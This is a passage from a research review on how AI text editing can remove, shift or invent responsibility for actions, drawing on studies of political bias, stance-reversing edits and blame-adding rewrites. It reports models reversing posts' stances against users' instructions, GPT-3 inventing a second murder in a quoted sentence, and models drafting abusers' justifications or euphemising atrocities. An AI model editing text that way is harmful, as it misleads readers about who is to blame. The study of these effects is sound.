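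A model can remove some actors more often than others even if who they are has no effect on its edits. In the television news that Moreno-Medina and colleagues studied, passives that name the killer, such as "killed by a police officer", were more common in stories about police killings than in stories about killings by civilians. A tool that cut every by-phrase to save words would therefore probably remove officers more often than civilians. Other general tendencies in AI editing, such as favoring abstract nouns, could also affect some actors more than others. To test whether identity itself matters, a researcher has to change who acted and keep the rest of the text the same.

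### Matched questions about opposing sides

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to matching questions about opposing political subjects. The 50 pairs of subjects include Islam and Christianity, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce, a US business lobby. The researchers asked each model to present each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, with five phrasings of each request, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

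GPT-5.5 then acted as the judge. It read both answers in a pair and gave 0 points for equal treatment, 1 for a slight bias and 2 for a frequent or obvious one. Its instructions described 38 techniques that can favour one side. Three of them bear directly on responsibility:

- using the passive to hide who did something bad
- using a nominalization for the same purpose
- blaming one side's failures on its character and the other's on circumstances

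Phan and colleagues converted the points into a percentage, where 100% means that the judge found no bias in any pair. GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0%, which corresponds to an average of about 1.2 points per pair, slightly worse than "slight bias". The percentage is not the share of pairs that the model treated equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3%. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest score (47.4%) and Grok 4.3 the lowest (25.2%).

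In one printed example, GPT-5.5's criticisms of two religions differ in who appears responsible. When asked to criticise Christianity, it wrote that "Christianity has often reinforced male authority". When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and wrote that "patriarchal interpretations of religious texts have been used to restrict women's rights". The first sentence makes the religion the agent, while the second uses a passive that leaves out who used the interpretations.

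Phan and colleagues do not report how often such differences occurred. The judge gave each pair a single score and used the list of techniques only as a guide, so a model could score badly without ever hiding an actor. The appendices break the results down by judge, phrasing and model, but not by technique.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 26.8% to 41.7% when other models judged it. In Phan and colleagues' results, several of the leading models change places when the judge changes, although they write that the ranking stays the same under every judge. GPT-5.5 ranked third of the six leading models in this check when it judged itself and last when Gemini was the judge. The phrasing of the request mattered even more. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% when asked to "argue" that something was good or bad, but 18% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was.

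Some unequal treatment may also be fair. Obama and Reagan held the same office but did different things, so an honest critic would not write the same paragraph about both. The models were also answering questions, so they selected which events and actors to mention. A model editing a text starts with the events and actors already in it, so it has less room to favour a side.

A model can also score well on consistency by being equally vague about everyone. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its chat service. Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but a separate score for how fully the model did what the user asked fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. An editor told to be fair to both sides might similarly obscure the responsibility of both instead of only one.

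Training worked better than instructions. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for answers that were balanced and useful. Its consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its usefulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

### Edits that change a post's stance

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models Twitter posts to improve and single-sentence arguments to turn into posts, covering 13 contested topics. Eight were open-weight models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers told every model to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

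Software then rated how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic. The table shows how often two of the models reversed a text's stance, according to these ratings.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
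| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from turning arguments into posts, and the others come from improving posts. Writers would probably notice and reject a post that contradicted them, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main analysis. They still found that the models moved opinions in a consistent direction on most topics.

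The software classified about 82% of the original posts on feminism correctly, so some of the reversals are probably errors. It might also classify the cheerful tone of AI writing as support, but that would not explain why both models pushed arguments against the death penalty. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, its edits moved in the expected direction, which suggests that the software detects real differences in opinion.

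Clinton and Trump are the only people among the topics, so posts about them give the closest comparison between actors. Gemma reversed the stance of 7.9% of pro-Trump posts but only 0.7% of pro-Clinton posts. However, the two sets of posts differed in more than the candidate's name, and GPT-5.6 Luna reversed few posts in either set.

A model can reverse a text's stance without changing who appears responsible. Changing "The police were right to shoot him" to "The police were wrong to shoot him" reverses the stance, but the police are still the agent. A model can also keep the stance but remove the police, as when it changes "The police should not have shot him" to "He should not have been shot".

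Some of the printed edits change both. One post noted that Trump "is moving up in the polls", without naming who is moving him. Ministral 3 8B changed this to "Americans keep choosing him to lead", which makes his rise their decision. Another post mocked worries about melting ice and ended with "#climatechangehoax". The same model rewrote it to warn that "our climate's under pressure" and end with "#ClimateAction". The edit removed the suggestion that somebody had invented climate change, but it didn't mention anyone causing it. The software recorded only the move from denial to concern.

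A model's stated opinions are also a poor guide to how it edits. The two correlated only moderately across models and topics (0.41). The models expressed positive opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to shift posts against it when editing. Asking a model what it thinks of the police may therefore reveal little about how it would edit a report on a shooting.

### How small biases could add up

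Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a social network in which many people use the same AI editor. Each simulated user repeatedly updates an opinion by this rule:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here *s* is the user's stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1. Because the editor changes the posts, users respond to opinions that differ slightly from what their contacts think. The users then write their own posts, which the editor also changes.

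In a simplified version, everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced and the editor changes every post. Each edit pulls a post towards a fixed neutral point, so that only a fraction *m* of its distance from that point remains. The final shift in average opinion is then the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *s*))

If *s* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, the final shift is 1.9 times the original. If users are less stubborn (*s* = 0.1), it is 4.7 times the original.

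A more realistic simulation used the connections among about 81,000 Twitter users and the changes that Gemma 3 12B made to real posts. When 60% of users relied on the editor for posts about abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round. But the users' opinions were invented, and real people may ignore posts, argue with them or stop using the editor.

Nobody has tested whether judgments of blame spread in this way. If they do, a small selective loss could matter more than it seems to in any one text, because it would keep pushing readers towards the same side.

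### A bias that came from one instruction

A company that builds a product on a model can also introduce a bias through the instructions it gives the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which Grok adds background to a post. They ran the feature's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, which produced 1,170 background claims. GPT-5.4 classified each claim.

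For posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half of the claims backed the post and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate the gap in support at 24 percentage points.

They then removed the guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from one line that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid of what others think.) Without that line, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

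The line doesn't mention abortion or take a side, yet it affected the two sides very differently. The feature ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, the leading model that scored best for consistency in Phan and colleagues' comparison. A model's good general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a product built on it is balanced. Grok was adding claims rather than rewriting, but an instruction such as "use a constructive tone" could plausibly affect the actors in an incident report unequally.

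### How readers judged rewritten news

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how readers respond to AI-rewritten journalism. They used ChatGPT and Grok to produce four versions of an article about local officials who no longer count on FEMA, the US disaster agency. The versions were either neutral or highly emotional, and presented either several perspectives or only one. Each of 180 Americans recruited online read one version, and another 45 read the original.

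The rewriting barely affected readers' judgments of the article. On a seven-point scale, they rated the original's bias at 5.0 and the rewrites' at 4.8 to 5.4. Trust was 5.4 for the original and 5.2 to 5.4 for the rewrites. Even the neutral version that left out opposing views seemed hardly more one-sided than the original (5.4 versus 5.3). The emotional versions did affect how people felt, raising disgust, for example, from 2.6 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

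Khatiwada and colleagues then told participants that a model had rewritten the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. They write in the abstract that this disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results section they report that trust fell by about a quarter of a point. The fall was barely significant, and they found no reliable effect of disclosure in another test.

These results could mean that readers overlook a missing perspective, or that many participants weren't reading closely. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 written answers, including some that were copied or clearly AI-generated, but kept those participants' ratings. They also didn't ask about blame, such as whether FEMA or the local officials would be at fault if help failed to arrive.

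A change to an article that the researchers tried but did not use is more relevant to responsibility. The article was about a bombing and a travel ban. A reviewer noticed that the AI version obscured the fact that the bomber was Egyptian, and so not from a banned country. Readers lost a fact they needed to judge the case for the ban, but a count of missing actors would not have caught this because the bomber was still in the text.

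The models also left out quotations without being told to, mainly in the neutral versions. Removing a quotation can hide who made an accusation, and a model that removed one side's quotations more often would also give readers less of that side's case.

### Changing only the actor

A direct test would have a model rewrite two reports that are identical except that an employer threatens an employee in one and the employee threatens the employer in the other. If the model removed the employee's threat more often than the employer's, the difference would have to come from the actor's identity. Studies that run this kind of test on AI rewriting are hard to find, whether they compare employers and employees, police and civilians, or opposing armies.

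*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, an older study cited in *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), had a similar design. It swapped Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and found consistent differences between the summaries. The study covered only two politicians and used summarising software that predates today's chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would rewrite a report about an employer.

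Other tests change the actor but ask the model for a judgment instead of a rewrite. Phan and colleagues describe work by Huff and Lucas, who found that models more readily classified an invented incident as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing. An AI editor that chose between "attack" and "incident" based on the actor's identity would shift responsibility without removing anyone from the text.

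*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the idea to international conflicts by giving seven open-weight models 5,600 pairs of prompts about legally equivalent acts by different countries. The models differed in how they described, judged and defended the acts, and in whom they held responsible. All seven were less even-handed about countries in tension or at war than about fictional or uncontested ones.

*BIPOLAR* (2025), which covers a single war, reports that every model tested evaluated Ukraine more positively than Russia, for good and bad events alike. The study measured positive and negative sentiment, so a model could describe Russia more harshly and still name both armies equally often.

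These results make selective rewriting plausible, especially for well-known actors. But part of the unevenness in *Poli-Bias* came from models that refused to answer or rejected the question's premise for one country but not the other. A user would notice if a model refused to edit a text, but might miss a milder form of the same reaction, such as changing "bombed" to "allegedly bombed". Zahraei and colleagues found that models add such doubts when a source contradicts what they learned in training.

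The risk is probably lower for unknown people, such as an unnamed nurse. But a model may still have learned general associations with nurses, managers or police officers, and only a test that swaps their roles could show whether those associations affect its edits.

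## What happens when a model is told to name the person who acted?

When a text doesn't identify who acted, a model told to name that person may make someone up. GPT-3 did this in the first study of such rewriting. Newer models are better at indicating when they lack information, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them.

### Making a killer look more responsible

Some people have good reasons to want to change who appears responsible in a text. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops in which participants labelled news about violence against women. It gives "he killed his wife" as an example of good reporting because the wording emphasises the perpetrator's responsibility.

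*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) turned this preference into a task for a model. Given a sentence about an act of violence, the model has to describe the same facts but make the perpetrator seem more responsible. In one example, "Woman murdered by husband" becomes "Man murders wife", which only rearranges information already in the sentence. In another, "A fatal stabbing" becomes "Someone stabbed another person to death", which adds an agent but doesn't identify them.

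The researchers used Italian news reports from 2012 to 2017, most of them about men who had killed women. They already had readers' ratings of how strongly 400 sentences blamed the killer, and a model's predicted ratings for 7,754 more. They paired low-rated sentences with high-rated ones about the same case, and checked by hand that both sentences in each pair described the same part of the story. This produced 2,571 pairs, but only 304 if each sentence is used only once.

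The paired sentences often differed in more than wording. In the first sentence of one pair, a woman was found dead at home and her partner is under suspicion. In the second, she was "massacred" and police have arrested him. The second sentence sounds harsher partly because it contains more incriminating facts, so a model that imitates such pairs may learn to add facts too.

Minnema and colleagues tried two kinds of model. One was mBART, a multilingual model. They trained one copy of it to rewrite sentences so that the killer seemed more responsible and another so that the killer seemed less responsible, and each copy trained on the other's output. Some versions also received details of the case, including the names of the killer and the victim, their relationship and the weapon.

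GPT-3 needed only a prompt, without any training. The simplest prompt told it to rewrite the sentence and "concentrate on the culprit", and another added ten of the sentence pairs. The researchers developed the most successful prompts by first asking GPT-3 to explain how the low-rated and high-rated sentences differed. Two of them separately turned its explanation into an instruction, used it to rewrite five sentences and kept the best results as examples for the final prompt.

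Four acquaintances of the researchers then judged rewrites of 50 sentences. They scored how responsible the perpetrator seemed and how well each rewrite preserved its source's content, both out of 10.

| System | Responsibility | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|
| mBART, sentence only | 2.14 | 7.72 |
| mBART, case details after the sentence | 2.50 | 6.78 |
| mBART, case details before the sentence | 4.50 | 3.62 |
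| GPT-3, simple instruction | 2.77 | 6.52 |
| GPT-3, ten sentence pairs | 2.08 | 8.17 |
| GPT-3, first set of chosen examples | 3.57 | 7.97 |
| GPT-3, second set of chosen examples | 3.84 | 6.60 |

GPT-3 with the first set of chosen examples had the best combination of scores. The raters did not score the original sentences for responsibility, so it is hard to say how much GPT-3 changed them. The basic version of mBART mostly copied its source and scored 2.14, so GPT-3's 3.57 probably reflects a real but modest increase. Even the examples in GPT-3's prompt, which a researcher picked as the best available, scored only 5.20 with three raters. These figures are rough because there were so few raters.

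### The murder that never happened

One source sentence was a quotation that didn't mention a killer: "How do you want us to feel, when there have been two deaths?" GPT-3 kept the question but attributed the deaths to "a man who has first killed his ex-wife and then his new partner".

According to another report of the case, a man stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself. GPT-3 had correctly guessed that a man killed a former partner, but it turned his suicide into the murder of a second woman. It also put this false accusation in a quotation from someone else.

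The similarity score is a poor check on such errors because the raters compared each rewrite with its source sentence, not with the facts of the case, and GPT-3 had kept everything the speaker said. Minnema and colleagues write that GPT-3 often invented missing information, but they don't count the cases.

The mBART version that received the case details first did better on the facts. It named a man and wrote that he had killed his wife with a knife, but it dropped the speaker's question and one of the two deaths. This version had the highest responsibility score in the study and by far the lowest similarity score. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable, since a sentence that identifies the killer has to differ from one that doesn't.

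Even when given case details, the model also added other information. For the woman found dead at home, mBART wrote that police had arrested a named man for her murder. The arrest was real, but it wasn't among the kinds of detail the researchers say they supplied. GPT-3 made a smaller change to the same source, turning a partner under suspicion into "the principal suspect", which strengthens the accusation much as dropping a hedge would.

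### Why an active sentence needs an actor

To put "The wrong dose was given" in the active voice, a writer needs a subject for "gave". If the text doesn't say who gave the dose, the writer has to find out, use a placeholder or guess.

Older rule-based software avoids guessing who acted. *Generating Animations from Screenplays* (2019) describes a program that turns passive sentences into active ones and inserts "Somebody" when there is no by-phrase. *Sentence Object Notation* (2018) describes a notation for storing the meaning of a sentence. If no agent is stored, the program that generates the sentence has to use a passive, such as "An apple was eaten".

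Finding the actor can require knowledge from outside the text. *Entity Graph Extraction from Legal Acts* (2022), which converts legal rules into active statements, discusses a UNESCO rule that a report "shall be brought to the attention of the General Conference". Earlier sentences mention two bodies that could do this, the Committee and the General Assembly, but experts know that the job belongs to the UNESCO Secretariat. A model that picked a body from those sentences would have named the wrong one. Similarly, an incident report might mention only a nurse and a doctor when a pharmacist made the mistake.

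Even adding "somebody" can make a sentence false. It is safe in "Somebody gave the wrong dose", but "The vial fell" doesn't imply that anyone acted, so changing it to "Somebody dropped the vial" may invent a culprit. An editing tool that requires a human subject in every sentence would therefore sometimes report accidents as people's mistakes.

### When the model can say it doesn't know

In the simple prompts they print, Minnema and colleagues told GPT-3 to focus on the culprit or to blame the killer entirely, but not what to do if the source didn't identify one. A current model might invent fewer people if allowed to write "someone" or to reply that the text doesn't identify who acted. The evidence on this is mixed and comes from tests in which models answer questions.

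Models do very well when "unknown" is one of the answer choices. BBQ, a test of demographic bias, includes questions about people that the text does not give enough information to answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model correctly chose "not enough information" every time on these questions. But this option is listed with each question in a multiple-choice test, and is usually not mentioned in a request to rewrite a sentence.

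In open-ended tests, models guess more. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a contest entry on answering questions from supplied documents, reports results for 97 questions whose answers were not in the documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku said it did not know for 79% of them. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, did so for 24% and often made up an answer.

Questions with several plausible readings were harder, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's score on them fell from 0.79 to 0.34. The test's creators had noticed that models tend to settle on one plausible reading even when the prompt tells them to ask for more information. "Who gave the wrong dose?" has more than one plausible reading if the report mentions both a nurse and a doctor.

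Sometimes a model notices that a fact is missing and fills it in anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary fact. The leading models tested declined to answer only 19% to 41% of them. Training on such questions helped, but a version of Qwen3 trained this way recognised the problem in 78% of cases and declined to answer in only 64%.

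Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training models to decide first whether a question was answerable and to stop if it was not. A rewriting tool could likewise check whether the source identifies the actor before rewriting. This check would not settle whether the tool should restore an actor the writer left out.

Universidad ORT Uruguay's *Artificial Intelligence and Femicide in Uruguay* (2024) describes a master's thesis that applied newer chatbots to the original problem. The students used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find biased wording in news about murdered women, and wrote prompts for rewriting the stories. They could reduce how much the chatbots made up, but they couldn't stop it entirely. The versions they used are now more than two years old.

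Current models probably invent actors less often than GPT-3 did. The risk is likely highest when the text mentions a plausible suspect and the user insists on a name, because a wrong guess would then look like a reasonable reading.

### Stronger verbs for the same people

A model can also make someone seem more responsible by choosing a more forceful verb, without adding anyone to the sentence. Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2022), in *To Prefer or to Choose?*, built a system that does this to characters in film summaries. They wanted to produce training sentences that would keep other models from learning to describe women as passive and men as active.

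Agency here means how active a person seems, and power means how much control the person has. "She chooses her future" gives the character more agency than "she accepts her future". Someone who "demands mercy" has more power than someone who "begs" for it, although both ask for the same thing.

An earlier system, by Ma and colleagues, favoured verbs from a list that labelled each one with a level of agency. In Stahl and colleagues' test, it gave characters the intended agency in 54% of sentences but the intended power in only 35%. A list also can't account for the way the same verb can make a person look strong in one sentence and weak in another. Stahl and colleagues' system therefore removes the original verb, looks for similar verbs and predicts each one's agency and power in that sentence. It then makes the suitable verbs more likely to appear in the rewrite.

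Six annotators compared 450 rewrites from each system. They ranked the new system first for preserving meaning 47% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier one. They also ranked the new system first more often for agency and for power.

The new system could still change what happened. One summary described Johnny as "enraged with the way Joe and Jake treat Ginny", with a blank for what he did to them. When asked for high agency and high power, the system wrote that he "defend[s] them", while a version that relied on the verb list wrote that he "attacks them". Both verbs make Johnny forceful, but "defend" has him protecting the men he is angry with.

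Stahl and colleagues warn that giving a victim more agency or power in a text can make them look like a perpetrator, and they recommend human supervision when people will read the results. Changing "The nurse received the wrong vial" to "The nurse took the wrong vial" would similarly move the mistake from whoever supplied the vial to the nurse, without adding anyone to the sentence.

### Asking a model to hide or invent blame

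People can misuse the same techniques to protect someone they know to be responsible. As a by-product of their training method, Minnema and colleagues produced a copy of mBART that learned to make killers seem less responsible. They don't report how well it worked.

A hospital manager who knows that the pharmacy mislabelled a vial might ask a model to make the report "sound less like our fault". The edited report could mislead even if every sentence in it were true. Tests of how often models agree to such edits are hard to find, but researchers have tested whether models will write excuses from scratch.

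Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems to write messages in which an abuser justifies digital abuse, such as tracking a partner or threatening her online. They sent each system 1,600 requests in December 2025. The table shows how often each one refused.

| System | Refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
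| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

The messages often played down the harm or shifted responsibility away from the abuser. Claude wrote a message in 54 cases, usually after a warning that the behaviour was wrong. ChatGPT complied with 19% of requests about a long-term partner but only 3% of those about a stranger. When the researchers changed only this relationship in 300 matched requests, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often for partners, and Claude 10.8 times as often.

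All six systems refused nearly every request when the prompt began with a statement that they would be judged under a European law on violence against women. They could therefore identify the harm, but most did not refuse without that reminder. ChatGPT and Claude would probably refuse less often if asked to soften an existing text, because such a request would contain fewer warning signs than these prompts, which described the abuse and often the victim's objections.

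Governments have also asked writers to disguise who did what. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 500 historical events, each with a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. With neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of the models' answers did not match the factual account. When the prompt asked for the distorted version, 81% to 97% did not match it.

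With neutral prompts, most of the models failed most often by softening or omitting the worst facts, for example through euphemisms or passives. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict", a nominalization that leaves out the killers. They don't report how many answers specifically hid the perpetrators.

Models may be less likely to add blame on request when the accusation is widely known to be false. *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset on conspiracy theories, includes an example in which a user asks for a more journalistic version of a claim that vaccines killed 50 million people in 1918. The model declines and explains that historians attribute the 1918 pandemic deaths to the influenza virus and secondary infections. It could correct the claim because the pandemic is well known, which is not true of the events behind most accusations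 against a nurse.

AI companies have begun to test for harmful requests that look like ordinary editing. Anthropic included copy editing in its tests of whether Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would help with influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens. In those tests, the simulated user gradually reveals an intention to deceive. The hospital manager would have no reason to reveal one, and "make this sound less like our fault" could also come from someone whose ward wasn't at fault.

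## How can a responsibility shift be measured?

Researchers can measure a responsibility shift by tracking each actor from the source text to the rewrite and recording whether the wording still presents that actor as having carried out the action. Most studies of AI editing have instead counted pronouns, nouns or changes of opinion, which can't show who lost or gained responsibility. Researchers have used each of the necessary steps separately, but no published study seems to have applied all of them to AI rewriting.

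### Following each actor through the rewrite

The source texts should describe events whose facts the researcher knows, for example from a completed investigation. Fictional incident reports also work, since the researcher decides what happened in them. Without the facts, nobody can tell whether an actor who appears only in the rewrite was correctly added or made up.

The researcher then matches the events in the two texts. "The nurse gave the wrong dose after the pharmacist had mislabelled the vial" describes two events, each with its own actor. Suppose a model changes this to "A labelling error led to a wrong dose during the nurse's shift". Both events remain, but the model has moved the nurse into a time phrase and removed the pharmacist. Models often split and merge sentences, so comparing events is safer than comparing sentences.

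For each actor in each event, the researcher records one of four positions, first in the source text and then in the rewrite.

| Position | Example | Counts as the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a causal verb | "The nurse gave the wrong dose" | Yes |
| By-phrase | "The wrong dose was given by the nurse" | Yes |
| Named elsewhere | "The wrong dose was given during the nurse's shift" | No |
| Absent | "The wrong dose was given" | No |

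The verb has to be causal, which excludes "The nurse received the wrong vial". Vague agents such as "someone" and hedged claims such as "The nurse may have given the wrong dose" each need their own label. If a summary leaves out the whole event, the researcher should record a missing event rather than a lost agent, because readers don't learn that anything went wrong.

A human editor should also revise the same texts under the same instructions. People drop actors too, especially when they have to shorten a text, so a model's figures mean little on their own. (Whether the human version deserves to be the standard for neutral rewriting is a separate question.)

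People who code the positions by hand need written rules, because Pullum showed that even published critics of the passive often can't recognise one. At least two people should code the same sample without knowing which text is the rewrite. Their raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two coders each labelled 80% of actors as agents at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

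Hand coding is also slow. Minnema, Ruggiero and colleagues (2022) argue that it limits how much text researchers can study and allows bias in which texts they select and how they read them. Software can process far more text, but it also makes errors.

### From positions to a number

For a group of actors, such as police officers, the shift is:

shift = share named as the agent after rewriting − share named as the agent before

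To find out whether a model treats two groups differently, the researcher subtracts one shift from the other:

selective shift = shift for group A − shift for group B

In an invented example, a model rewrites 100 sentences about police officers' actions and 100 about civilians' actions. Each sentence has one event and one actor.

| Group | Agent named before | Lost | Gained | Agent named after | Shift |
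|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 80 | 22 | 2 | 60 | −20 points |
| Civilians | 80 | 7 | 3 | 76 | −4 points |

The selective shift is −20 − (−4) = −16 points, so the police lost more than the civilians did.

To check how much of this could be chance, the researcher gives each sentence a score of −1 if it lost its agent, +1 if it gained one and 0 if nothing changed. The average score for a group is its shift, and the variance of the scores is:

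variance = (lost + gained) / number of sentences − shift²

- Police: 24/100 − (−0.20)² = 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20
- Civilians: 10/100 − (−0.04)² = 0.10 − 0.0016 = 0.0984

If the two sets of sentences are independent, the standard error of the selective shift is:

√(0.20/100 + 0.0984/100) = √0.002984 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 10.7 points, in each direction, so it runs from about −27 to −5. It doesn't include zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

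A study should record the losses and gains as well as the totals. Someone who had only the totals, and treated the sentences before and after rewriting as unrelated samples, would get an interval from about −33 to +1, which would make the same result look compatible with chance.

Even the narrower interval understates the uncertainty if many of the sentences come from the same few articles, because a model that starts writing vaguely may keep doing so for the rest of the article. Moreno-Medina and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their study of television news by grouping all sentences about the same victim when they calculated standard errors.

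A selective shift can also appear when a model treats all groups alike. Suppose it removes a quarter of the named agents from every group. A group whose agents were named 80% of the time falls to 60%, and a group at 40% falls to 30%. The first group drops 10 points more than the second, so the selective shift is −10 points. That figure correctly describes the change in what readers see, even though the model favoured neither group.

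The loss rate is the number of lost agents divided by the number named before the rewrite. In the police example, it is 22/80, or 27.5%, for officers and 7/80, or about 9%, for civilians. The model was therefore about three times as likely to remove an officer as the agent.

Suppose also that a human editor revised the same sentences, producing shifts of −6 points for the police and −5 for civilians. The editor's selective shift would be −1 point, so 15 of the model's 16 points would be beyond the editor's.

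### Counting passives and nominalizations

Counting grammatical constructions is quicker than tracking actors. Two 2026 studies used such counts on texts that were not AI rewrites, and their results show what the counts can miss.

Tao and colleagues studied earnings calls using PassivePy, a program that works out the grammatical relations between the words in each sentence, then looks for patterns such as a form of "be" followed by a past participle. They report that it agrees with human coders 98% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-negative rate of 2.2%.

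Even with these error rates, many of the passives the program finds could be false alarms, because passives are rare in these calls. The program found one in about 65 of every 1,000 sentences. If it wrongly flags 2.7% of sentences without a passive, about 26 of those 65 would be false alarms. This assumes that the error rate is the same for earnings calls as for the texts used to test the program. In a comparison of source texts and rewrites, these errors would cancel out only if the program made them equally often in both.

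The number of passives is still related to share returns. Among the firms whose earnings most exceeded forecasts, shares beat a benchmark by 4.38% on the day of the announcement when managers used the fewest passives, and by 2.74% when they used the most. The difference disappeared over the following quarter.

But a passive count can't show who has escaped responsibility. Tao and colleagues read some of the calls with the most passives and found that managers mainly used them for events they presented as outside their control. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, a manager at the health care company Lantheus said that "elective procedures have been postponed", which leaves out the hospitals that postponed them. The same manager used the active voice for the company's own loss, an impairment "that we wrote off".

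Tao and colleagues also count a sentence only once, however many passives it contains. But the program can count each passive and pick out the agentless ones, according to PyPI's *PassivePy* page. A researcher could therefore use it to find sentences that may have lost an agent, then check them by hand.

Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, studied how researchers assign responsibility when they write about generative AI in higher education. Using simple rules to search 366 titles and abstracts, Poudyal found 800 passives, 780 of them without a named agent, and 1,152 nominalizations related to responsibility, such as "governance" and "accountability". Counting only passives would catch "outputs should be verified" but miss "verification is essential", although both leave out who should do the verifying.

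Poudyal's count of duties comes closer to tracking each actor. It covers 166 expressions, such as "must" and "accountable for", and records who bears each duty. In 33 cases, the text named nobody. In another 30, it gave the duty to something like a policy or a curriculum, which can't carry it out without people.

The study also linked an actor to an action when the actor came before the verb with no more than six words between them. A rule like this could count the nurse as the giver in "The nurse was given the wrong vial". Poudyal acknowledges that the rule also misses negation, so it could count "The nurse did not give the wrong dose" as an accusation. The counts are therefore rough, and Poudyal recommends checking them with a parser and a second human coder.

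### Labelling who did what

Semantic role labelling avoids some of these mistakes because it looks for the agent of each verb, wherever the agent appears in the sentence. It needs a second program to work out which words refer to the same people. Otherwise, a researcher might count an agent as lost when a model has only replaced "they" with "the pharmacists".

Moreno-Medina and colleagues used both kinds of program, but only on sentences that contained certain verbs, such as "kill", "shoot" and "strike". A study of hospital reports would need a different list of verbs. They also ignored the choice between words like "rioter" and "demonstrator", because such choices are hard to identify in a large collection of texts. An AI editor could replace one of these words with the other without affecting any of their measures.

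Role labellers also miss things. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (2026) compared the output of AllenNLP, an open-source toolkit, with labels in a standard reference collection and found that the toolkit missed some roles and some whole predicates (the verbs or other words that the roles belong to). Rules could repair some errors, but most required human judgment.

If the labelling software misses an agent in a rewrite, the rewrite will seem to have removed that agent. Suppose 80% of sentences name the agent both before and after rewriting. If the software misses 5% of the agents in the source texts but 15% in the rewrites, the measured rates will be 76% and 68%, an apparent drop of 8 points when the true rate has not changed. This could easily happen if AI rewrites contain longer sentences or more abstract nouns. Researchers should therefore check the software's errors separately on a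 sample of source texts and a sample of rewrites before relying on it.

Large language models can also label roles, but *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were less accurate than smaller models built for the task. The researchers tried to close the gap by letting the language model look up descriptions of each verb's roles and correct its own answers. Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the gap may no longer exist.

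### A model trained on readers' ratings

Grammatical labels don't show how readers understand a sentence, so for *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) asked 240 Italian students to rate 400 sentences from news about murdered women. Each student answered one of three questions: whether the sentence focused on the murderer, whether it presented the death as caused by a person, or whether it blamed the murderer. Students also gave separate scores for alternatives such as the victim, an emotion or nobody.

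The table shows how strongly readers felt that different kinds of sentence focused on the murderer, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Wording | Example | Focus on the murderer |
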